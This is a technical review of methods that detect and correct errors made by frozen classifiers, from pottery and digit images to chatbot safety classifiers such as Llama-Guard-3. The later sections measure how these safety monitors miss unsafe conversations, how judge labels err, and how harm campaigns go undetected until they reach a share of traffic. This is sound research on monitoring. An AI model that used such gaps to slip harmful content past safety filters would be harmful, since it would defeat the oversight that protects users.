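In both formulas, $\varepsilon$ allows for the share of examples below a threshold differing somewhat from the true share. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, the probability that this difference exceeds $\varepsilon$ at any threshold is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$ for $m$ examples. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes such a difference less likely but also weakens the guarantee, so the formulas use the value that gives the best result.

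The first guarantee is weak when there are few errors. If an operator sets the threshold to reject 90% of the known errors, it promises to reject this share of new ones:

| Known errors for the label | Guaranteed share of new errors rejected |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 46% |
| 100 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 84% |

The proof also requires the labelled examples to be independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive in use, so drift invalidates the guarantee. The examples must play no part in training the classifier or in choosing its feature vector or the score function $h_j$. If an engineer picks the function that best separates a set of examples, those examples will look easier to separate than new ones.

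An operator can meet this last condition by using some labelled examples to choose $h_j$ and others to set the threshold, but this leaves fewer errors for each. One label in the experiment below had 45 known errors. Using only 22 of them to set the threshold would have lowered the guaranteed rejection rate from 54% to about 47%.

### The pottery test

Tyukin and colleagues tested the corrector on photographs of broken pottery from five types of vessel. The frozen classifier was an InceptionV3 network, whose 512-number feature vectors they reduced to 14 principal components. They built the corrector with 3,540 extra labelled images. The classifier had mislabelled 2,012 of these, far more than a handful.

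The classifier alone labeled about 42% of the 887 test images correctly. The corrector issued labels for 157 images, of which 108 (69%) were correct, and withheld the other 730. The published rates imply that about 470 of the withheld labels were wrong. Flag precision, the share of withheld labels that were wrong, was therefore about 64%, only slightly above the classifier's overall error rate of 58%.

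The "conditional recall" that the researchers report for each vessel type is precision. Recall is the share of vessels of a given type that are labelled correctly, while precision is the share of labels for that type that are correct. The five columns of the results table contain 207, 31, 28, 569 and 52 images. The test set contained 205, 182, 144, 182 and 174 vessels of the five types, so the columns must group the images by the label the classifier gave them.

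Precision improved for all five types. Tyukin and colleagues conclude that type 4 fell from 98% to 47% while the others improved, because they compare these precision figures with the original classifier's recall. The next table gives the precision comparison, calculated from the published counts and rates, and the share of the classifier's errors that the corrector failed to withhold.

| Predicted type | Precision before | Precision among issued labels | Errors issued | Upper bound on errors issued |
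|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 64% | 81% | 12% | 19% |
| 2 | 48% | 69% | 31% | 43% |
| 3 | 57% | 65% | 58% | 39% |
| 4 | 31% | 47% | 4% | 9% |
| 5 | 71% | 74% | 73% | 46% |

The corrector made more errors than the bound allows for types 3 and 5. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of such errors in the test set, 12 for type 3 and 15 for type 5. That is plausible for type 3, since a result at least this bad would occur about 14% of the time if the true rate were exactly at the bound. It is less plausible for type 5, where the same calculation gives about 3%.

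The broken independence condition is another possible cause. The researchers acknowledge that they used the same examples to choose the score functions and set the thresholds because they lacked labelled data. On those examples, the corrector issued 33% of the type 3 errors and 40% of the type 5 errors, compared with test rates of 58% and 73%. Score functions that fitted the examples too closely would produce this pattern.

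The guarantee for correct labels also seems to have failed for type 4. The researchers don't report that bound, but their counts imply that the corrector should have issued at least about 15% of the correct type 4 labels. It issued 15 of about 174, or 9%.

This corrector is the best option only if a missing label does between about 31% and 64% as much harm as a wrong one. Below that range, an archaeologist would do better to ignore the classifier and identify every piece by other means. Above it, issuing all of the classifier's labels is better.

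## Can the monitor supply the right label when there are many classes?

A monitor can sometimes supply the right label when there are many classes, but much less reliably than it can detect errors. With 100 classes, a monitor that has detected an error must still pick the right label from the other 99. Correction is more reliable when the monitor has information that the classifier lacks, or when few of the other labels are plausible.

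### How SelfChecker chooses a label

*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) presents SelfChecker, a monitor that raises alarms and suggests a replacement label, called *advice*. It builds on earlier evidence that a network can reach the right answer in a middle layer and lose it by the final one. In the paper's example, a network labels a handwritten 6 as a 1. Its first convolutional layer responds to the image much as it does to a 1, but the second and third respond as they do to a 6.

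Before release, SelfChecker learns how each layer usually responds to each class. It runs the training images through the network and applies *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bell curve on every observed value and adds up the curves. For $m$ observed values $x_1,\dots,x_m$ of a single feature, the estimated density at $x$ is

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{mh}\sum_{i=1}^{m}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right),$$

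where $K$ is the bell curve and $h$ sets its width. SelfChecker uses the multidimensional version on whole layers, after dropping neurons whose output hardly varies. The rest of the method works as follows:

1. **Each layer infers a label.** For a new image, SelfChecker computes the density of the layer's features under every class. The class with the highest density is that layer's inferred label.
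2. **Validation data determine which layers vote.** For each label the classifier can give, SelfChecker tries every combination of layers on validation images. It keeps the combination with the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of flag precision and detection rate.
3. **The chosen layers vote on an alarm.** SelfChecker provisionally flags the prediction if at least half of them infer a different label from the classifier's.
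4. **A weighted vote produces the advice.** Each candidate label has its own set of layers, which also depends on the label the classifier gave. The candidate's score is the share of those layers that infer it, multiplied by a weight.
5. **The advice checks the alarm.** If the winning candidate is the classifier's original label, SelfChecker cancels the alarm. A similar vote can raise an alarm that the first vote missed.

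The weights reflect which mistakes the classifier usually makes. Suppose the classifier wrongly labelled 30 flagged validation images as 1, and 24 of them were sevens and 6 were twos. If the chosen layers identify both digits with 90% accuracy, the weight is $24/30\times0.9=0.72$ for 7 and $6/30\times0.9=0.18$ for 2. The label 7 then outscores 2 even if only half the layers for 7 infer a 7 and all the layers for 2 infer a 2.

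### What the advice achieved

Across ten combinations of network and dataset, SelfChecker flagged an average of 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. ConfidNet, the learned confidence estimate described earlier, flagged 54% of wrong predictions in the same tests. Dissector flagged 60%, but it also flagged nearly 8% of correct predictions.

Replacing labels was much less successful. The advice raised accuracy by an average of 0.138 percentage points on datasets with 10 classes and lowered it by about 0.65 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100. The published rates imply the following approximate counts for six of the tests, each on 10,000 images:

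| Network and data | Classes | Errors | Errors flagged | Flagged errors given the right label | Correct labels replaced | Net change in correct labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-16, digits | 10 | 113 | 84 | 65 (77%) | 31 | +34 |
| ResNet-20, clothing | 10 | 726 | 376 | 97 (26%) | 91 | +6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 783 | 386 | 131 (34%) | 107 | +24 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 792 | 413 | 62 (15%) | 59 | +3 |
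| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3,321 | 2,797 | 376 (13%) | 439 | −63 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3,048 | 2,468 | 426 (17%) | 493 | −67 |

On CIFAR-100, SelfChecker detected 81% of ResNet-20's errors, and 83% of the predictions it flagged were wrong. But it found the right label for only 17% of the errors it detected. It needed to do so for 20% to offset the 493 correct labels it replaced with wrong ones.

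Xiao and colleagues give two reasons for the worse results on CIFAR-100. Finding the right label among 100 is harder, and there were only 100 validation images per class, compared with 1,000 for CIFAR-10. In their experience, the advice improved accuracy when there were more than 200 validation images per class.

These numbers understate the shortage because SelfChecker chooses layers and weights for each pair of given label and true label. With 100 classes, there are 9,900 pairs in which the two labels differ. If VGG-16 was about as accurate on the 10,000 validation images as on the test images, it made about 3,300 errors there, or one for every three pairs. With 10 classes, there would have been about nine errors per pair. VGG-16's 16 layers can form 65,535 combinations, so a few errors aren't enough to identify the best one reliably.

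The number of classes is only part of the explanation, though. SelfChecker corrected about the same share of ResNet-20's detected errors on CIFAR-10 (15%) as on CIFAR-100 (17%). On CIFAR-10, guessing randomly among the other nine labels would have corrected 11%. The result turned negative on CIFAR-100 because mistaken flags increased faster than detected errors.

SelfChecker's advice seems more useful for checking alarms than for replacing labels. When Xiao and colleagues switched off the final check on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-100, SelfChecker detected 103 more errors but wrongly flagged 437 more correct predictions. They didn't compare the advice with the classifier's own second choice, so it isn't clear whether the layer votes give better labels.

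### Regenerating the input

*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, by Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, presents SelfChecker++, an extended version of SelfChecker. SelfChecker++ uses the same alarm, but replaces each flagged image with a similar artificial one and runs the classifier again to get the replacement label.

The artificial image comes from a *generative adversarial network*. This consists of a generator $G$, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and a second network that tries to distinguish its images from real ones. Training makes the generator's images resemble the training data. For a flagged image $x$, SelfChecker++ searches for the list of numbers that minimises

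$$\lVert G(z)-x\rVert^2.$$

It starts from two random points and takes 200 steps from each. The classifier then labels the best match. In one example, the classifier had labelled a 7 with a crooked middle stroke as a 1. The generated version had a straighter stroke, and the classifier labelled it correctly.

This works particularly well against adversarial examples, because the generator tends not to reproduce the small changes that mislead the classifier. On mixtures of ordinary and adversarial images from three 10-class datasets, the classifiers alone averaged 48.68% accuracy. SelfChecker raised this to 51.20%, and SelfChecker++ to 69.57%.

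Accuracy improved most on digits, from about 52% to 84%, and least on CIFAR-10's colour photographs, from 48% to 57%. Regenerating every CIFAR-10 image, whether flagged or not, cut accuracy to 27%. The generator loses details that the classifier needs, so regeneration makes sense only when the original label is probably wrong.

These results show that SelfChecker++ can often undo an attack, but not how often it corrects ordinary mistakes, because the researchers report no separate accuracy for ordinary images. They also report no label-replacement results for 100 classes. With ResNet-20, SelfChecker++ took 259 milliseconds to check and regenerate a flagged image, compared with 43 for SelfChecker.

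### Rules for detecting and relabelling

*Error detecting and correcting rules* (EDCR) use explicit conditions instead of layer votes. A condition is any fact about an input, a sensor or a model that may indicate an error, such as a vehicle moving too fast for its predicted type or a second classifier disagreeing. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025) review the method and prove several results about it in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*.

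Their example is a classifier that gives each car both a brand and a country, and labels one car "Toyota" and "US". A detection rule treats this combination as an error in the brand:

$$\text{error}(x)\leftarrow \text{toyota}(x)\wedge\text{us}(x)$$

The arrow means that the left side follows if the right side is true, and $\wedge$ means "and". A correction rule then assigns another brand:

$$\text{dodge}(x)\leftarrow \text{toyota}(x)\wedge\text{us}(x)$$

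The contradiction is good evidence of an error but weak evidence that the car is a Dodge. It could be a Ford, or a Toyota with the wrong country label. An engineer supplies the possible conditions, and an algorithm learns from labelled examples which conditions indicate errors and which new label to assign.

### What relabelling does to precision and recall

Let $P$ and $R$ be the classifier's precision and recall for "Toyota". Let $s$ be the share of Toyota predictions that meet the condition, and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. If the system removes the label whenever the condition holds, precision changes by

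$$\frac{s}{1-s}\bigl(q-(1-P)\bigr),$$

and recall falls by

$$(1-q)\,s\,\frac{R}{P}.$$

Precision therefore improves only if Toyota predictions that meet the condition are wrong more often than Toyota predictions in general. Recall cannot improve, because removing labels doesn't identify any more Toyotas. Shakarian and colleagues prove both formulas without assuming that errors and conditions are independent.

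Suppose a test set contains 1,000 Toyotas, and the classifier labels 1,000 cars "Toyota", 800 of them correctly. Precision and recall are then both 80%. If the condition holds for 100 of these predictions and 70 of those are wrong, removing the 100 labels leaves 900, of which 770 are correct. Precision rises to 85.6% and recall falls to 77%.

Relabelling the 100 cars "Dodge" also affects the precision of the Dodge label. The *limits of reclassification* theorem covers this effect. If the share $r$ of relabelled cars that really are Dodges is no higher than the label's existing precision, the relabelling can't raise that precision and will usually lower it.

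The theorem concerns only the precision of the label that receives the new cases. Overall accuracy follows the earlier rule for replacing labels and rises whenever $r>1-q$.

Suppose the classifier had already labelled 500 cars "Dodge", 450 of them correctly, and that 50 of the 100 flagged cars are Dodges. Relabelling all 100 as "Dodge" lowers the precision of that label from 90% to 83%. But the system gets 20 more cars right, because it gains 50 correct Dodge labels and loses 30 correct Toyota labels.

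If the 70 mislabelled cars were instead 25 Dodges, 25 Fords and 20 Jeeps, relabelling all 100 flagged cars as "Dodge" would fix 25 labels and make 30 correct ones wrong. Shakarian and colleagues point out that a corrector needs a further condition that tells the flagged cases apart to avoid this problem.

The learning algorithm for EDCR discards a relabelling rule if the new label would be right no more often than the existing precision for that label. This is not the comparison that determines overall accuracy. In the first example, the algorithm would reject the rule that gets 20 more cars right. It could also accept a harmful rule if the existing precision for "Dodge" was very low.

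### Tests on travel and vehicle images

In *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023) used EDCR with networks that classify GPS records into five modes of travel: walking, cycling, bus, car and train. The conditions came from a speed limit and five further classifiers, each recognising one mode.

| Network | Flag precision | Detection rate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
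|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LRCN | 99.6% | 78.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| LRCN with attention | 99.9% | 94.1% | 75.1% | 76.3% |
| CNN | 98.7% | 98.2% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

Detection F1 scores are high, from 0.875 to 0.984, but accuracy barely improves. If both sets of results came from the same test data, the rules found the right label for only about 1% to 7% of the errors they detected.

This is surprisingly low. Each wrong label has only four possible replacements, so the most common one must be right at least a quarter of the time. With such precise flags, always choosing the most common replacement for each predicted mode of travel would have raised accuracy by about 5 or 6 points, assuming that replacement was known. The strict threshold for learning rules is one likely reason this didn't happen. A relabelling rule had to be right more often than the network's existing predictions for the new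 label, so the algorithm may have rejected many useful rules.

The researchers also removed walking and driving from the training data and tested on all five modes. The rules couldn't assign either missing label, but accuracy still improved by 6.4% to 8.5%, which the researchers attribute to error detection. When they also used 20% of the walking and driving examples to learn the rules, all three networks reached about 65% accuracy, an improvement of 17% to 18%. A few examples of a missing class may therefore help more than additional rules about classes already in the training data.

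*Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) tested detection rules on images with both a general and a specific label, such as "tank" and "T-72" for a military vehicle. The learned rules identified which pairs of labels contradict each other, and they also used predictions from other models.

The F1 score for detecting errors was 83% on military vehicles, 78% on 50 ImageNet categories and 66% on 36 OpenImage categories. A neural network that the researchers trained to detect errors scored 80%, 69% and 64%.

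The vehicle classifier gave the wrong specific label to about 740 of 1,621 test images, but its two labels contradicted each other on only 126. Checking for contradictions alone would therefore have missed most of these errors, so the rules needed the other models to find them.

Kricheli and colleagues also raised the accuracy of the specific vehicle labels from 54% to 62%, but they did this by training a model with the learned rules as constraints. That gain therefore isn't evidence that the rules can correct a frozen classifier. Shakarian and colleagues still list the use of consistency to correct labels as an open question.

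With only two classes, a prediction flagged as wrong can only be changed to the other class. Lee, Ngu and colleagues (2024) used EDCR to predict whether a metal's price would spike in *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach*. For the best cobalt model, the share of spikes detected rose from 65% to 85%, while precision fell from 82% to 80%.

### Narrowing the choice

A corrector can avoid most of the difficulty by changing only certain kinds of error. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, group a classifier's labels into two broad categories, such as cats and dogs or benign and malignant. Their corrector uses the classifier's full list of probabilities in three steps:

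1. A set of decision trees estimates whether the label is wrong.
2. If so, a second set estimates whether the right label belongs to the other broad category.
3. If it does, the corrector issues the most probable label in that category. Otherwise it keeps the original, because the classifier's second choice may be worse.

A classifier's full list of class probabilities can contain useful evidence that is missing from its top label. Suppose a classifier gives one dog breed a probability of 30% and three cat breeds 25%, 25% and 20%. The top label is a dog, but the animal is probably a cat. Switching to one of the two most likely cat breeds raises the chance of getting the species right from 30% to 70%, but lowers the chance of getting the exact breed right from 30% to 25%.

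The method made both exact and broad labels more accurate in two of the tests. With 37 breeds of cat and dog, accuracy on the exact breed rose from 76.9% to 77.6%, and confusions between cats and dogs fell by about 7.7%. With seven types of skin lesion, exact accuracy rose from 79.2% to 83.5%, and confusions between benign and malignant lesions fell by 34.1%. On prostate tissue in four classes, confusions between benign and malignant samples fell by 12.6%.

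On the animal photographs, 38% of the first step's flags were mistaken. Replacing every flagged label could have introduced many errors, but the corrector changed only the flagged labels that also seemed to name the wrong species.

The facial-emotion correctors built by Lebedev and colleagues also narrow the choice of label. Each set of boosted trees uses the network's hidden features to test for a single emotion, the one missing from the network's training. This yes-or-no question is easier than finding the right label for an arbitrary error.

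| Missing emotion | Examples for the corrector | Faces recovered | Other faces given this label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Happiness | 1,477 | 81% | 9.5% |
| Neutral | 791 | 59% | 7.2% |
| Surprise | 426 | 52% | 1.5% |
| Disgust | 208 | 48% | 2.9% |
| Sadness | 616 | 24% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 101 | 24% | 0.1% |
| Anger | 216 | 20% | 0.2% |

The happiness corrector recovered about 1,200 of 1,506 happy faces and changed at most about 155 correct labels to wrong ones. It affected sad faces most, mislabelling 12.4% of those the network had labelled correctly.

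The disgust corrector correctly changed the labels of about 106 faces to "disgust" and wrongly did the same to about 105 others. Fewer than ten of those 105 had been labelled correctly before, so most were wrong both before and after. Replacing one wrong label with another doesn't affect accuracy, but it can matter if some errors are more serious than others.

The gap between correction and full training was widest for the emotions that were hardest to recognise. A network trained on all seven emotions identified 78% of sad faces and 67% of angry ones.

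### Bringing in new information

A corrector is more likely to find the right label if it can use information that the classifier didn't. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) tests this with extra classifiers that recognise simple concepts in artificial images. Rules then combine these concepts into a label for the whole image.

The three original classifiers labelled 39% to 51% of the images correctly, while the rules reached 67% to 85%. The individual concept classifiers had an average accuracy of only 74% to 87%, but together they often provided enough evidence to override the original label. However, the researchers designed the images so that each one satisfies exactly one rule. Concepts and labels rarely correspond so neatly in real photographs.

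*DIALER* (2026), a system for recognising rare classes in video on devices with limited computing power, also gets its evidence from extra models. It passes adjusted features through the same frozen classifier to obtain a candidate label. For some cases it then runs another vision model and uses that model's score to decide whether to change the current label. Every image has a usable label throughout, so the system can stop whenever it runs out of time.

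The latest work on error-detecting rules takes the final label from several complete classifiers. Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, used six models that locate and label objects in aerial images, each trained for different weather. The team used rules only to detect errors, although they noted that correction rules would fit the same framework.

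For each model and class, the method stores three typical feature vectors. A small classifier uses a new object's distances from all of these vectors to estimate the probability of an error. An optimisation step then selects which models to use for which classes, aiming to label as many objects as possible while limiting how often the selected models give the same object conflicting labels. If a conflict remains, the method uses the most confident model's label.

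Under normal conditions, the method was about as accurate as the best form of majority voting. It did better than ordinary voting when an attacker made some of the models agree on wrong labels. With 90% of the targeted labels changed, its average F1 score was 0.42, compared with 0.35 for ordinary voting. However, the researchers had used the true labels to remove detections that matched no real object, which an operator couldn't do in deployment. The method also has to run all six models, so it needs much more computation than a small corrector.

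### How much harder is naming the right label?

The number of classes determines how precise the flags must be before replacement is sure to help. Suppose a classifier has $K$ classes, and a share $q$ of its flagged predictions for one label are wrong. The commonest true label among those errors accounts for at least $q/(K-1)$ of the flagged predictions. Replacing them all with that label is therefore certain to raise accuracy if $q/(K-1)>1-q$, which simplifies to

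$$q>1-\frac{1}{K}.$$

The required flag precision is 50% with two classes, 80% with five, 90% with ten and 99% with 100. Lower precision can be enough if the classifier usually confuses the same few labels, or if the corrector can tell which alternative fits each case. SelfChecker's flag precision for ResNet-20 was about 87% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 83% on CIFAR-100, which has 100. These figures are about 3 and 16 percentage points below the guaranteed level.

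Outside the digit tests, SelfChecker detected between 42% and 84% of each network's errors, but found the right label for only 13% to 34% of those it detected. The same flags would have been far more useful for withholding labels. On CIFAR-100, withholding ResNet-20's flagged predictions would have reduced the error rate among the remaining labels from 30% to 8%, and 70% of images would still have received a label. Replacing the flagged labels instead made the network slightly less accurate.

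## When does flipping a two-way decision help?

Flipping a two-way decision helps when more than half of the flipped decisions were wrong, assuming both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If one of two labels is wrong, the other must be right, so the monitor doesn't have to choose a replacement. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, SelfChecker's replacements lowered ResNet-20's accuracy even though 83% of the decisions it flagged were wrong. On a two-way task, flipping decisions flagged with the same precision would correct 83 for every 17 it spoiled.

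Flipping a group of two-way decisions helps when more of them are wrong than right. Such groups are hard to find when a well-trained classifier is doing the task it learned, because few exist. They are more likely when the operator wants to apply a different policy from the one the classifier learned.

### How Regime-Conditional Verification works

Sandoval and Topcu designed Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV) for this situation. They tested it on three classifiers that screen chatbot conversations: Llama-Guard-3, WildGuard and Beaver. Each reads a user's message and the chatbot's reply, then labels the pair "safe" or "unsafe". RCV works as follows:

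1. A judge labels example conversations according to the operator's written policy. The judge can be a person or a language model, and in these experiments it was OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano.
2. The frozen classifier processes the same examples, and RCV records its verdict and the feature vector from its last hidden layer.
3. RCV divides the examples by verdict and trains a *probe* on each group. A probe here is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability that the verdict is right.
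4. A calibration map for each verdict, fitted on separate examples, adjusts these probabilities to match how often the verdicts really are right.
5. In use, the classifier's verdict determines which probe to apply. RCV flips the verdict if the estimated probability that it is right is below one half.

For a feature vector $z$ and verdict $y$, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\sigma\bigl(a_y\,v_y^{\top}z+b_y\bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

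where $v_y$ contains the probe's weights, and $a_y$ and $b_y$ are the slope and intercept of the calibration map. This requires only a few thousand parameters per verdict. On test data, the estimates differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points.

### Why each verdict needs its own probe

A "safe" verdict can be wrong only because the classifier missed a violation, and an "unsafe" verdict only because it blocked something harmless. A single calibration map has to average over these two kinds of error. Suppose both verdicts can receive the same uncalibrated score. Let $w$ be the share of items with that score that have a "safe" verdict, and let $q_s$ and $q_u$ be the probabilities that the "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts among them are right. The best single map assigns them all the probability

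$$m=w\,q_s+(1-w)\,q_u.$$

If 90% of these verdicts are "safe" and right 95% of the time, while the other 10% are "unsafe" and right only 40% of the time, the map gives $m=0.895$. Because this estimate is closer to the accuracy of the more common verdict, the monitor would not flip the "unsafe" verdicts, even though 60% of them are wrong.

Separate calibration maps would fix this example but not every case, because they can only stretch, shift or reverse the output of a probe that uses the same weighted sum of features for both verdicts. The two verdicts may need different weights. For example, the best evidence that the classifier missed a violation might be that the chatbot agreed to help with something harmful, while the best evidence of an unnecessary block might be that the user was asking about a novel.

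In practice, separate probes also helped more than separate maps. With a shared probe and a shared map, Beaver agreed with the judge on 86.7% of items in one dataset. Separate maps alone raised this to 88.9%, and separate probes alone raised it to 92.0%. Using both brought no further improvement. The version with separate probes and maps had higher agreement than the fully shared version in all 60 comparisons, which covered all six combinations of classifier and dataset with ten random splits each.

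### What the flips achieved

The two datasets were PKU-SafeRLHF, with 16,422 conversations, and WildGuardMix, with 11,708. "Agreement" is the share of verdicts that match the judge's.

| Classifier and data | Agreement before | Agreement after | Missed unsafe items caught | Safe items blocked before | Safe items blocked after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-Guard-3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% | 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% | 8.0% |
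| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% | 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% | 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% | 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama-Guard-3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% | 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% | 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% | 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

Agreement with the judge rose in all six cases. Disagreements fell by 62% for Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, but by only 19% for WildGuard on WildGuardMix. Unlike the share of missed unsafe items caught, the agreement figures account for flips that release unsafe items the classifier had correctly blocked.

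The share of safe items wrongly blocked rose in three cases. The largest increase was for Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it rose nearly fivefold. Total errors there still fell by 133 per 1,000 items, because missed unsafe items fell by more than wrongly blocked safe items rose.

RCV can also add a rule that a classifier never learned. The policy in these experiments prohibited the chatbot from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contained nothing harmful. Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver were not trained on this rule, and on PKU-SafeRLHF they detected violations of it about 12 percentage points less often than violations of the rules they had learned. RCV reduced this gap to at most 1.8 points. WildGuard, which had learned the rule, already detected 91% of violations on this dataset, and RCV made almost no difference.

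### Hidden layers or a different threshold?

Some of these gains don't require access to hidden layers. Sandoval and Topcu also trained probes whose only input was the classifier's score for "unsafe". Such a probe can do little more than move the threshold at which the classifier calls a conversation unsafe. For Beaver, this raised agreement on PKU-SafeRLHF from 78.7% to 88.6%, about three-quarters of the full gain, and the result on WildGuardMix was similar. Beaver had flagged too few conversations as unsafe under this policy, so an operator with access only to its scores could fix much of the problem with a new threshold.

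The score was much less useful for the other two classifiers. It raised Llama-Guard-3's agreement on PKU-SafeRLHF by about one percentage point and brought no improvement in the other three cases. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the score-only probe caught 22% of the unsafe conversations that Llama-Guard-3 missed, compared with 70% for the hidden-layer probe. According to Sandoval and Topcu, the classifier is often confident that these conversations are safe, so its score contains little evidence of the mistake.

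They also checked whether the probes were just detecting suspicious words. Probes trained on the frequencies of words and letter sequences in the text caught between 7% and 56% of the missed unsafe items, at least 21 percentage points fewer than the hidden-layer probes in every case. The hidden layers therefore contain evidence about errors that neither the final score nor simple word counts provide.

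### Whose labels count as right?

A corrector trained on a judge's labels will also learn the judge's mistakes. Sandoval and Topcu therefore compared the verdicts with the labels supplied with the datasets, which RCV had not used in training. On this measure, agreement rose in four cases and fell in two:

| Classifier and data | Agreement with dataset labels before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-Guard-3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.2% | 92.2% |
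| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama-Guard-3, WildGuardMix | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 98.7% | 95.7% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 90.3% | 93.8% |

The judge agreed with 92% of the dataset labels on PKU-SafeRLHF and 93% on WildGuardMix. Flipping tends to move a classifier's agreement rate towards the judge's, which helps a classifier that starts below the judge but can harm one that starts above it. For example, flipping raised WildGuard's disagreements with the WildGuardMix labels from 13 to 43 per 1,000 items. However, WildGuard's initial agreement rate was unusually high because much of this test data came from its own training set.

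Sandoval and Topcu describe the dataset labels as human, but language models helped produce them. About 10,000 of the 11,708 WildGuardMix items came from its training portion. According to *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 labeled most of the replies in that portion. When people checked 500 items, their majority verdict on whether the reply was harmful matched GPT-4's label 82% of the time. The test portion has labels from three human annotators, but they agreed only moderately on whether replies were harmful.

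Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) report in *PKU-SafeRLHF* that the dataset's human annotators saw GPT-4's recommended label and analysis before making their decision. Comparing the flips with the dataset's labels therefore gives a useful second opinion, but it doesn't establish how often independent human reviewers would approve of the flips.

Some disagreements reflect different policies. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that borderline PKU-SafeRLHF items changed label when judged under a different written policy, mainly when a reply neutrally presented facts that could help someone cause harm. Flipping the decision on such an item can be correct under one operator's policy and wrong under another's.

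The quality of a model's labels also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found language models better at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated safety judges with 6,642 human-verified labels on replies to harmful requests, most of which were deliberate attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. GPT-5-Nano was not one of the judges, and the sample contained only replies that another automated judge had already called harmful, so it was harder to judge than ordinary traffic. The result still matters for RCV because its repair process needs new labels when the traffic has changed.

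### Detecting drift from the estimates

The probes can also help detect drift without true labels. If they are well calibrated, the average estimated error probability for "safe" verdicts equals the share of those verdicts that are wrong. Drift can make the probes less well calibrated, so RCV monitors the estimates for changes instead of relying on their average.

For each verdict, RCV counts how often the estimated probability of being right falls below 0.5 and how often it falls below 0.95. A running total for each count rises when low estimates are more common than in normal traffic and falls when they are not. RCV raises an alarm if any total reaches its limit. Watching the classifier's block rate would be less effective, because a new kind of harmful request that the classifier misses doesn't raise that rate.

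A test of this used Llama-Guard-3 with WildGuardMix. The probes' training excluded ten categories of harm, such as fraud and violence. Each simulated campaign then added one of these categories to recorded traffic. After 2,000 normal items, the new category's share rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. RCV detected all 100 campaigns, ten for each category.

The median alarm came when the campaign made up 11.5% of incoming traffic. At that rate of increase, about 7,300 items had arrived since the campaign began, including roughly 420 from the campaign itself, so an operator can expect some harm before the alarm.

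RCV also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs without a campaign. Those runs were variations on a single stream, so they are weaker evidence than 90 independent samples. A simpler test that compared the classifier's recent scores with earlier ones also detected all 100 campaigns. Its median alarm came slightly later, at 13.4% of traffic, but it raised no false alarms. The simpler test may be the better choice for an operator who only wants to detect this kind of drift.

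### Repairing the probes

After an alarm, the operator labels 300 recent items and RCV retrains the probes. RCV accepts the new probes if, on another 300 labelled items, the system catches at most 5 percentage points fewer unsafe items than before the drift and wrongly blocks at most 5 points more safe ones. If the probes fail this test, the operator can add labels up to three more times before fine-tuning the classifier.

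New probes passed this test in 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, including those for testing. When Sandoval and Topcu removed the labelling limit and used all the suitable data they had, 87 episodes passed.

These figures probably overstate how much the repairs helped. Of the 79 successful episodes, the new probes caught a larger share of unsafe items than the old ones in only 44, the same share in 27, and a smaller share in 8. In those last 35 episodes, the old probes would also have met the requirement for catching unsafe items, so a pass often means that the system was still good enough without retraining.

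The test is also imprecise. One set of 300 items contained only 47 unsafe ones. Each unsafe item therefore counted for 2.1 percentage points, and the 5-point allowance amounted to about two items.

The imprecision affected the one episode in which the researchers later fine-tuned the classifier. Fine-tuning alone increased the share of unsafe items it caught by about 6 percentage points, but in four of five training runs it also blocked too many safe ones. Adding retrained probes brought all five runs within the limits on a larger test set of 2,820 items. But the original classifier with retrained probes also stayed within the limits on that set, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary.

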